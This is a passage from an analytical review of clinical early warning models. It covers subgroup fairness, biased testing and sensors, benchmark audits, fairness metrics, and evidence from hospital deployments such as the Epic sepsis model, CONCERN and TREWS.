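An ordinary test can also hide poor results for groups of patients, such as those who share an age, sex, ethnicity or type of insurance.

### Small groups and rare events

Suppose 5% of the 10,000 admissions in the cohort come from one ethnic group. At the same prevalence of 2%, the group has 500 admissions and 10 events. If researchers use 60% of the data for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, they train on about six of these events and test on two. With two test events, the measured sensitivity for the group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the model found none of the group's 10 events but 80% of the other 190, its overall sensitivity would still be 76%.

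Dividing patients by several characteristics at once leaves even fewer events in each group. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) divided 4,400 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV into 30 groups by ethnicity, gender and insurance. The stays included 494 deaths, but the median group had only five.

A model can predict outcomes for a small group about as well as for other patients if the warning signs are the same, because it can learn from those other patients. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022), men made up only 0.6% of the breast cancer patients, yet the model predicted survival about as well for men as for women. Training on a single group, such as Black patients, gave worse results on almost every measure than training on all patients.

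### Unequal testing, sensors and labels

A model has less data about a group of patients if staff test that group less often. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared Black and White emergency patients at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, White patients were 9.1 percentage points more likely to have a full blood count. When the researchers matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, the gap shrank to 1.7 points (63.0% against 61.3%). White patients were also slightly more likely to have a blood culture (10.3% against 9.5%), while Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage (19.3% against 17.2%). The gaps in Ann Arbor were similar.

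*Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of unequal lactate testing among 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis in Boston. Black patients had somewhat higher odds of a test on the first day (odds ratio 1.19), and women had 6% fewer tests over the stay than men. However, the study included only patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria, so it left out those whose infection nobody suspected.

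Unequal testing can also bias the labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups have a bloodstream infection, and doctors order cultures for 40 of the infected patients in one group and 30 in the other. If researchers label untested patients as uninfected, the recorded rates are 4% and 3%. A model that reproduces these rates looks perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the true risk is 5% in each. No evaluation with the same labels can reveal the error. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, 2022) calls such differences in testing rates disparate censorship. The gap in cultures among the matched Boston patients is much smaller. If the extra cultures were as likely as the others to find an infection, Black patients would have about 8% fewer recorded infections at the same true rate.

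Other labels depend on access to care before the patient reaches hospital. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, perhaps because they had less access to doctors. Death in hospital is less affected by this problem, since staff record it whether or not anyone ordered a test.

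Sensors can be biased too. Pulse oximeters estimate oxygen saturation from how much light a finger absorbs, and they tend to overestimate it in people with dark skin, as *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) explains. A nurse, a NEWS2 score and a learned model may therefore all miss the same dangerously low oxygen level.

*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) shows that no single correction factor would make detection equal, because the readings differ in more than their average. A hypothetical alarm that sounds when the reading is below 92% illustrates the problem:

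- In group A, readings average 1 point too high, with a standard deviation of 2. The alarm misses 2% of patients whose true saturation is 87%.
- In group B, readings average 3 points too high, with a standard deviation of 3. The alarm misses 25% of such patients.
- Subtracting 2 points from group B's readings gives both groups the same average error, but the alarm still misses 9% in group B.
- Subtracting 4 points reduces this to 2%. But the alarm then sounds for 25% of group B patients whose true saturation is a normal 95%, compared with 2% in group A.

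If a model is calibrated differently across patient groups, using a single alert threshold can lead to differences in care. For example, if two patients each have a true risk of 6%, the model might predict 6% for the first but 4% for the second because it underestimates risk in the second patient's group. A threshold of 5% would then produce an alert only for the first patient.

### An audit of the MIMIC-III benchmark

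Many researchers compare new methods with a public benchmark that Harutyunyan and colleagues built on MIMIC-III. One of its models is a channel-wise LSTM that predicts death in hospital from 17 variables recorded in the first 48 hours of intensive care. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, tested this model on MIMIC-III and on 6,407 stays at Stanford, then retrained it on the Stanford data. They kept the benchmark's alert threshold of 50%.

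| | MIMIC-III | Stanford, original model | Stanford, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among test stays | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| AUPRC | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Sensitivity | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 61.8% | 65.8% | 78.3% |

The model identified only 20% to 25% of the patients who died and was barely more accurate than a model that never alerts (88% on MIMIC-III and 90% at Stanford). Röösli and colleagues blame class imbalance and tried SMOTE without success. The threshold seems a more likely cause. When Afrose and colleagues recalibrated an LSTM from the same benchmark and tuned its threshold, it had a sensitivity of 61% and a positive predictive value of 40%, with a similar AUROC of 0.86.

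The model did not receive ethnicity, gender or insurance as inputs, but its performance differed between patient groups. On MIMIC-III, its rankings were less accurate for patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, than for privately insured patients, although the two groups had almost the same death rates (8.5% and 8.3%). This gap disappeared when the researchers tested the original model at Stanford and returned when they retrained it there. Its predictions were worse for Black patients than for White patients in all three tests. Its performance did not differ consistently between men and women.

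Black patients had a lower death rate in MIMIC-III, which should lower the model's AUPRC for them because the chance level of AUPRC equals the prevalence. Röösli and colleagues argue instead that the lower death rate should have helped the model, which would make its poor results more striking. The AUROC results are better evidence of a gap, but its size is uncertain because only about 33 of the 354 Stanford stays by Black patients ended in death, and the retrained model's test set contained only some of these.

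Calibration was also uneven. On MIMIC-III, the model predicted an average risk of 10.4%, but 11.6% of patients died. It underestimated risk most for patients with Medicare, who are mostly over 65, and slightly overestimated it for Medicaid patients. At Stanford, the average prediction was 7.0% against an actual rate of 10.2%, and the model underestimated women's risk more than men's. After retraining, the model's average risk was more accurate for Black patients than for any other ethnic group, but it was worst at ranking them by risk. A hospital that checked only average calibration would have missed this poor ranking.

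### Double prioritized bias correction

Double prioritized bias correction copies events from one group at a time and builds a separate model for that group. Afrose and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Choose a group, such as Black patients, and copy its training patients who had the event. Adding one more set of copies at a time, up to 19, gives 20 training sets including the original.
2. Train a model on each set.
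3. Recalibrate each model on validation data that contain no copies. Find the three thresholds with the highest F1 for all patients, and keep the one with the best balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity).
4. Take the three models with the highest balanced accuracy, and choose the one with the highest AUPRC in the chosen group.
5. Use that model only for new patients from the same group.

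With six training events in the group, 19 sets of copies bring the total to 120, all from the same six patients.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks from MIMIC-III and two from SEER, an American cancer registry. The MIMIC-III tasks were to predict death in hospital (14,681 training stays) and deterioration within 24 hours (about 2.4 million training examples). The SEER tasks were to predict five-year survival of breast cancer (199,000 training patients) and lung cancer (164,443 training patients).

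Before correction, the model for predicting death in hospital had a sensitivity of 50% for Black patients, 83% for Hispanic patients and 51% for patients aged 90 or over. The correction increased sensitivity by between 6% and 38% in the four groups the researchers highlight. These gains appear to be relative, since the researchers report a rise from 51% to 66% in the oldest patients as 29%. For breast cancer, the largest gain was 30%. The ratio of the highest to the lowest group sensitivity fell by between 15% and 24% across the comparisons by race and age for these two tasks.

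The paper also reports a 163% gain in sensitivity for Black patients, but this compares the new model with the old one using a separate threshold for each group. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so the old model's sensitivity must have been below 40% with that threshold, worse than the 50% it achieved with the common threshold. Group thresholds changed the results little in large groups and made them worse in small ones, probably because the researchers had few events there for choosing a threshold.

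Sensitivity improved, but for patients under 30, specificity fell enough to lower balanced accuracy. Afrose and colleagues also warn that a corrected model may perform worse if a hospital uses it for all patients. A hospital would therefore need to maintain several models, record race reliably and decide which model to use for patients who belong to more than one group, such as a Black patient aged 92.

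It is also unclear how much of the gain is specific to each group. Across the four tasks, the model built for a group had the highest sensitivity in that group in 16 of 24 comparisons, but in only three of six for death in hospital. For that outcome, the model built by copying the records of Black patients who died had a higher sensitivity for Hispanic and Asian patients than the models built for those groups. A fairer test would compare the old and new models with the same number of alerts in each group. The method also assumes that labels and measurements are equally reliable in all groups, so it cannot correct for biased oximeters or missed diagnoses.

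### Equal error rates and calibration

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have very different error rates in two groups. The next table divides the cohort of 10,000 admissions into groups A and B. The model gives every patient the correct risk of 0.5%, 4% or 20%, but a larger share of group A is at high risk. The alert threshold is 5%, except in the last column.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, threshold of 2% |
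|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at 0.5%, 4% and 20% risk | 1,200; 500; 300 | 6,800; 1,000; 200 | 6,800; 1,000; 200 |
| Events | 86 | 114 | 114 |
| Alerts | 300 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 35% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 2.0% | 14.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Net benefit, with harms weighted as at 5% | 0.0237 | 0.0039 | 0.0026 |

With one threshold, an alert means the same in both groups, but the model misses 30% of the events in group A and 65% in group B. Lowering the threshold for group B makes the sensitivities equal and the false positive rates similar. But a patient with a 4% risk then gets an alert in group B and not in group A, and an alert is three times as likely to be correct in group A.

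This conflict arises whenever prevalence differs and prediction is imperfect. Let a be the average predicted risk of patients who have the event, and b the average for those who do not. If the model is calibrated, the average predicted risk in a group equals its prevalence π, so

π = π × a + (1 − π) × b

If the error rates were equal in both groups at every threshold, the groups would also have the same a and the same b. Only one value of π satisfies the equation for a given a and b, unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). Two groups with different prevalences therefore cannot have both calibrated risks and equal error rates at every threshold. The error rates can match at a single threshold by coincidence, or if the hospital sets a different threshold for each group.

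If an alert brings the same benefit and harm in both groups, it is usually better to correct calibration within each group and then use a common threshold. In the example, equal sensitivity would require 1,000 more alerts in group B for patients whose risk is too low to justify one, which would reduce the net benefit for the group the change was meant to help. Separate thresholds make sense if the benefit or harm differs, for example because treatment causes more side effects in one group. Low sensitivity in one group is still worth investigating, because the model may lack information that would separate high-risk from low-risk patients in that group.

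Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose judging fairness by the net benefit within each group. These values show whether a change helps or harms each group, but they are not directly comparable between groups because a group's net benefit cannot exceed the prevalence of the outcome in that group.

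Narrowing a gap in sensitivity may do little for patients' outcomes. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, a logistic regression that estimates the risk of urinary infection in young children with fever and recommends collecting urine by catheter when the risk is 2% or more. In 2022, its developers replaced race with two clinical inputs, which significantly narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black and other children. But the average expected value of the resulting decisions, which the researchers based on the costs of care, stayed at 0.950. The gap in this value between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but this change was not statistically significant. The comparison of catheter decisions covers only 292 children, so the study cannot rule out a real improvement.

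### Fairness measures in practice

Researchers have a confusing number of fairness measures to choose from. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 in 42 publications. Of the 63 measures, 33 depend on an alert threshold and 19 came from work on health care. Only one, net benefit within groups, measures clinical usefulness.

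Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUROC between groups and giving a calibration plot for each. They advise against comparing accuracy, F1 or AUPRC, which favours groups with more events. They also advise against equalised odds, a popular measure that combines sensitivity and the false positive rate, because reporting the two separately is clearer. They suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group rather than demanding equal results.

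Al Noman and colleagues' audit of an LSTM that predicts death in intensive care shows why equality alone is a poor goal. When they reweighted the training data, false positive rates fell close to zero in every group, but median sensitivity also fell, to between 15% and 45% across ethnic groups, compared with about 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods. The groups became more equal on one measure because the model rarely alerted for anyone. AUROC remained high, so a lower threshold might have restored much of the sensitivity.

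Retraining only the network's final layers on equal numbers of patients from all 30 groups reduced the false positive rate from about 31% to 23% for Medicare patients and from 23% to 18% for Medicaid patients, while sensitivity stayed at about 80% or higher. The retrained model found 80% of deaths among Black patients overall, 94% among Black women with Medicare and 40% among Black women in the "other" insurance category. That 40% is two of five deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 77%, so it is weak evidence of a difference.

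Many researchers do not check for unequal errors. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent papers on predicting cardiovascular disease or COVID-19 and found none that reported a fairness measure. Those who do check may overlook groups without legal protection. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health care from 2020 to 2024. About 90% compared groups defined by legally protected characteristics such as race or sex, and only 14% used clinical factors.

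Matos and colleagues also found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness measures and have little guidance on sample size. By a rough calculation, a hospital would need about 60 events in a patient group to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points. If 2% of the group have the event, that means 3,000 patients, and if the group makes up 5% of admissions, the hospital would need records of 60,000 admissions that it had not used for training. A smaller hospital could combine several years of data or pool its results with other hospitals.

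## What happened when hospitals used the alerts

An alert helps a patient only if somebody responds, the response changes the treatment and the treatment works. Tests on past records cannot show whether this happens, so the evidence has to come from hospitals that used alerts in practice. Most hospitals with published results used regression, decision trees or fixed rules, and deep learning has a much shorter record in clinical use.

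### The Epic sepsis model since 2021

Epic's first sepsis model was already in wide use when University of Michigan researchers published an external validation in 2021. They analysed close to 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It alerted for nearly one in five patients, and those patients had a 12% chance of sepsis during the rest of their stay.

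The paper, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reported that the model flagged 18% of patients and missed 67% of sepsis cases. Flagging the same share of patients at random would have missed 82%. The researchers argued that Epic had in essence trained the model to predict sepsis at the point when clinicians recognised it, which is little help with the cases clinicians miss. Kamran and colleagues' later analysis of predictions made before treatment supports this explanation.

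Other hospitals had different results. Tuttle and colleagues cite AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first model. Some of that range comes from which predictions were counted, and some from differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Signs of sepsis probably stand out less where many patients have abnormal readings for other reasons.

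Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version was a penalised regression (one whose training keeps the weights small) with the same weights at every hospital. The second uses gradient-boosted trees trained on each hospital's own records, with Sepsis-3 as the label. Neither version uses deep learning. The second ranks patients better, but Wong and colleagues still found a high alert burden and large differences between health systems. These validations measured only accuracy, so they cannot show whether either version saved lives.

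### Trials that assigned alerts at random

The strongest evidence that an early warning system can reduce deaths comes from a trial of CONCERN, which is based on nurses' documentation. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more often and may add a comment to the chart. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, colleagues rarely view these comments. CONCERN deliberately uses informative sampling, turning patterns in these checks and comments into an hourly risk score that the whole team can see.

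The trial randomised hospital units rather than patients, because the same nurses and doctors care for everyone on a unit. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 admissions. If the two groups were the same size, about 165 patients died in the units with CONCERN and 285 in the others.

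Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the risk of death fell by over 35%. The raw rates give a 42% reduction, so the lower figure is presumably adjusted for differences between the groups. Hospital stays were more than half a day shorter on average, and the risk of sepsis fell by 7.5%.

Patients monitored by CONCERN were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care. Such transfers count as adverse events in many models, but here they may have been part of the benefit, because staff moved patients who needed more care. In a trial that used transfers as its main measure of harm, CONCERN could have looked like a failure.

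Randomising units instead of individual patients makes the results less precise, because patients on one ward share staff and routines. The formula given earlier for repeated labels applies here too. With about 811 admissions per unit and a correlation of only 0.001 between patients in the same unit, each unit counts as 811 / 1.81, or about 448, independent patients. The trial's 60,000 patients would then count as about 33,000, which is still a large sample.

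Both accounts describe the model only as machine learning, so the trial is better evidence for using nurses' observations than for any type of model. The result also may not apply to hospitals where nurses document differently. If nurses write fewer optional notes, or learn to add them to raise a score, the signal will change.

An older trial found no such benefit. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, a statistical algorithm generated alerts for 571 patients on eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. For some patients, chosen at random, the system sent the alerts to a rapid response team, which brings critical care skills to the ward. For the others, it hid them. About 17.8% of patients whose alerts reached the team went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of the others. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the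 difference runs from roughly 7 percentage points lower to 6 points higher, so the trial could not rule out a useful or harmful effect.

### Before-and-after studies

Most hospitals introduce an alert everywhere at once and compare outcomes with the period before. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) made this comparison in two ward areas of a British hospital in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*. Their system did not use a learned model; it measured vital signs and notified a rapid response team of abnormal ones. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%).

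This design is prone to confounding, where something other than the alert differs between the groups and affects the outcome. In a before-and-after study, that can be anything that changed over time, such as staffing, the season or the mix of patients. Hospitals may also introduce an alert after an unusually bad year, when deaths would probably have fallen anyway. In the British study, orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135. The second group may have been sicker, which would hide some of the benefit, or the extra visits may have prompted more end-of-life conversations.

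Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published a much larger study of the Epic Deterioration Index in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. The index updates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and automatically calls the rapid response team when the patient reaches the highest category. The Hospitalist describes it as an ordinal logistic regression, a form of regression for outcomes in ordered categories, so it is not deep learning. In a comparison of several scores, it ranked patients less well than the original paper-based NEWS, with an AUROC of 0.808 against 0.831.

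The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs them, gives these results:

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response call | 25.3% of stays | 37.5% of stays |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risk and 24% lower without it, so differences in recorded risk explain part of the fall. An 18% reduction in odds would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, a drop of 3.3 points instead of the unadjusted 4.5.

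Even the smaller drop would mean one fewer death for about every four additional stays with a rapid response call. That would be a remarkably large effect if the extra calls were the only cause, but the team may also have reached other patients sooner. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls. *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, from AONL, an American organisation for nursing leaders, mentions other changes at the health system: a new sepsis alert and a programme for reviewing deaths. These could explain some of the improvement if they overlapped with the study period.

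The death rate among high-risk patients could also have fallen because the group came to include milder cases. If staff measured patients more often after the launch, they could have picked up more brief abnormal readings, which would have moved some milder cases into the highest category. Suppose a hospital had 1,000 high-risk patients before the launch, of whom 231 died, and the same patients plus 331 milder ones afterwards. If 5% of the extra patients died, the death rate would fall to 18.6% even if the alert saved no one. The high-risk group would have to grow by a third for this to explain the whole result, so comparing its size before and after the launch would be a simple check.

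Boussina and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) ran a before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. After the launch, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from earlier trends (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), and staff more often completed the recommended set of treatments. Comparing with a trend is better than comparing two averages because it accounts for a decline that had already begun, but it doesn't account for other changes made at the same time as the launch.

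It is more plausible that an alert reduced deaths if there is evidence that treatment also changed. In ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, patients flagged by a rule-based alert had a 14% relative reduction in mortality and were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. A general improvement in patients' health could explain the lower mortality but is unlikely to explain the faster antibiotics. Giving antibiotics faster also has a downside, because some flagged patients have no infection.

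### Comparing fast and slow responses

TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) is a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. Its published predecessor was a form of regression rather than a deep network. Adams, Henry and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 that TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and how they presented, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert was confirmed within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

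Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the comparison measures the association with quick confirmation. The effect of having TREWS could be larger or smaller. Clinicians also did not choose at random which alerts to confirm quickly. Suppose 1,000 patients have an obvious infection and a 10% risk of death, and another 1,000 have a confusing mixture of illnesses and a 20% risk. Suppose also that doctors confirm 80% of the alerts for the first group within three hours and 40% for the second, and that confirming an alert has no effect on any patient's risk of death.

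| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within 3 hours | 80 of 800 died | 80 of 400 died | 160 of 1,200 died (13.3%) |
| Not confirmed within 3 hours | 20 of 200 died | 120 of 600 died | 140 of 800 died (17.5%) |

Fast confirmation appears to reduce mortality by 4.2 points although it has no effect. Comparing patients within each column removes this false effect, and statistical adjustment is meant to do the same. But adjustment works only for recorded differences, and a doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis often isn't recorded. A ward that is slow to confirm alerts may also be short of staff and slow in everything else.

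The bias can run the other way if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look most ill. The fast group will then have a higher risk of death, and the comparison will understate the benefit. The TREWS result is encouraging because the study was large and adjusted for severity. It is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, and Adams and colleagues called for trials to confirm it.

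### Patients near the threshold

Researchers can get closer to a randomised comparison by studying patients near the alert threshold. Those who score just above it are much like those who score just below, but only those above get an alert. A regression discontinuity study fits one trend to the patients below the threshold and another to those above, then measures the jump between the two trends at the threshold. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this design to the Epic Deterioration Index, using records of 9,938 patients at one academic centre. At the threshold, patients who got an alert were 10.4 percentage points less likely than those who did not to need a rapid response call, move to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could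 be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

The result applies to patients near the threshold, who may have more to gain than those already in obvious danger. Rapid response calls are harder to interpret as an outcome than deaths and cardiac arrests, because the number of calls depends on how a hospital uses the alerts. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, an alert prompted nurses and physicians on four general medical units to work through the case together, which could have replaced some calls, and a fall in calls counted as success. In New Jersey, alerts from the same index went directly to the rapid response team, so calls rose, and a fall would have meant that the system had failed.

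Another option is to generate alerts for everyone but send only some of them. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study that did this with a machine-learning score for 2,740 patients on four units in New York. Staff were 43% more likely to escalate care for patients whose alerts they received, and fewer of those patients died. Both groups were in hospital during the same period, which removes the effect of changes over time. But the researchers did not assign the alerts at random, so differences between the units could explain part of the result.

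### A comparison with NEWS in Denmark

A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested whether a learned model adds anything to a simple score, using records from 2,080,765 encounters at 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) gives its main results. The study compared how many deaths within 24 hours were correctly identified by NEWS and by an XGBoost model that also used laboratory results and medical history. No hospital acted on the model's predictions.

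| Patients | Additional deaths identified by XGBoost, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9 at most |
| NEWS of 0 to 4 | 0.9 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 78.1 |

If the first figure applies to each encounter, it comes to about 400 additional deaths identified over six years, or four to five per hospital per year. Whether that justifies the cost depends on how many of those deaths staff could have prevented, which the study can't show.

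Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for high-risk patients, but the figures support this less clearly than they seem to. Very few patients with a low NEWS die within 24 hours, so no model could identify many more deaths per 10,000 of them. Patients with a NEWS of 7 or more die far more often, but under British guidance they already receive an emergency assessment, so an extra alert may change little. A warning could be most useful before the few deaths among patients with a low score.

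The researchers weighted patients to allow for treatment that might have prevented a death, but such weights can account only for what staff recorded. For low-risk patients, a simpler score that left out blood pressure and temperature was almost as good as NEWS. It made only 0.1 fewer identifications per 10,000, so nurses might be able to take fewer measurements. Among high-risk patients, simplified scoring made 60.2 fewer identifications per 10,000.

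### How treatment changes the data

When staff act on a model's predictions and prevent events, the model looks less accurate. In the cohort of 10,000 admissions, the three-group model flags 500 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, and 100 of them have the event. Suppose the hospital launches the alert and an unusually effective response prevents 80 of those events. Only 4% of the flagged patients then have the event, so the predicted risk of 20% appears too high.

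| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 500 flagged patients | 100 | 20 |
| Events among all patients | 200 | 120 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Eighty correct alerts now look false because the record shows a warning followed by no event. The model also appears to overstate the flagged patients' risk by a factor of five. Someone who looked only at these measures might switch off a system that had cut adverse events by 40%.

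Retraining on the new records can be worse than keeping the old model. The 500 patients still have the same dangerous readings when the alert goes off, but only 4% now have the event because staff treat them early. A retrained model would predict a 4% risk for such patients, below the hospital's alert threshold of 5%. The alerts would stop, staff would no longer treat these patients early, and the 100 events would return. Retraining again on those records would bring the alerts back.

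Real alerts prevent a much smaller share of events, so the effect would usually be a gradual drift towards lower risks. Adding treatments to the model's inputs does not fully solve the problem. Doctors give more treatment to patients who seem sicker, so the model may learn that antibiotics are a sign of danger without learning that they also reduce it.

A better target is the risk a patient would have without the extra response. Researchers can estimate it from records made before the launch, if patients and ordinary care have not changed much since, or from patients whose alerts the hospital withheld at random. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a specified treatment. Such models need data from large randomised trials, or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and hospital records are seldom that complete.

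### A harmful model that stays accurate

Conversely, a model can harm patients and look better as a result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy and illustrate it with radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital that used to offer it to everyone decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It identifies them with a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit most.

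The following numbers are hypothetical. There are 100 patients in each group, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival when the tumour grows slowly.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 50 | 30 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude the model had improved.

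A calibration check would detect a change, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% of them survive. The usual remedy is to recalibrate or retrain the model. The updated model would correctly predict 30% survival and pass every later calibration check, but the same patients would still be denied treatment because of its predictions.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is never updated and is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then for every type of patient either the treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect. In their setting, stable calibration therefore means the model was useless for deciding on treatment. If using the model brought only a small benefit, the change in calibration could be too slight to notice.

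Early warning systems usually direct more treatment to patients at high risk. For that case, the theory links the change in AUROC to benefit or harm as follows:

| Care before the model | AUROC after launch | What happened | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Falls | High-risk patients gained from treatment | Beneficial |
| Nobody treated | Rises | Treatment harmed high-risk patients | Harmful |
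| Everyone treated | Rises | Low-risk patients did better without treatment | Beneficial |
| Everyone treated | Falls | Low-risk patients did worse without treatment | Harmful |

If a treatment helps everyone and nobody received it before, alerts that prompt staff to give it to high-risk patients will lower the AUROC, as in the cohort. A sepsis alert could become a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy if it led staff to give large amounts of fluid to patients whose hearts could not cope. More of the flagged patients would then die, and the alerts would look more accurate. The danger is greater when a hospital uses predictions to withhold something, such as a scarce intensive care bed.

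The table depends on the strong assumptions that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. On a real ward, doctors treat some patients before any alert, so a fall in AUROC cannot prove that an alert works. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful self-fulfilling prophecies could occur without extreme treatment effects, and that the AUROC could rise by more than 0.1.

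### Silent trials and local recalibration

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but nobody sees its output. The trial shows how many alerts staff would receive, as well as problems that don't show up in old records, such as laboratory results that arrive too late for the prediction. The hospitals in New Jersey ran a similar validation phase in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A committee found the Deterioration Index too sensitive, made adjustments and set the highest alert level at a score of 60. The committee also decided to send alerts to the rapid response team instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse.

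The evidence for silent trials is indirect because it consists of faults that hospitals found before patients were exposed to them. For example, Tuttle and colleagues found a high rate of false alerts while Epic's updated sepsis model ran silently. Many hospitals skip this step, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally.

A silent trial has to run long enough to include a useful number of events. If 2% of admissions have an event, observing 100 to 200 events takes 5,000 to 10,000 admissions. A silent trial can't show whether staff will respond well to the alerts, so good results justify a trial in which staff see the alerts, but they don't show that the alerts will help.

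The silent period is also the best time for local recalibration, because no alert has yet changed any outcome. If a hospital recalibrates after the launch, it may conclude that the model overestimated risk when the alerts had actually prevented events. There is strong evidence for adjusting a model to each hospital, since Wong and colleagues needed very different thresholds at their four sites to reach the same sensitivity. The better results of Epic's second sepsis model are weaker evidence for local training, because Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis.

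### Monitoring after launch

Drift is a change in patients, measurements or care that makes a model less accurate over time. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because COVID-19 had changed its patient population so much. Hospitals can detect a change like this within days by tracking simple measures such as the number of alerts per 100 patients, the share of patients with a lactate test and the share of missing values. It takes much longer to collect enough outcomes to recalculate the AUROC.

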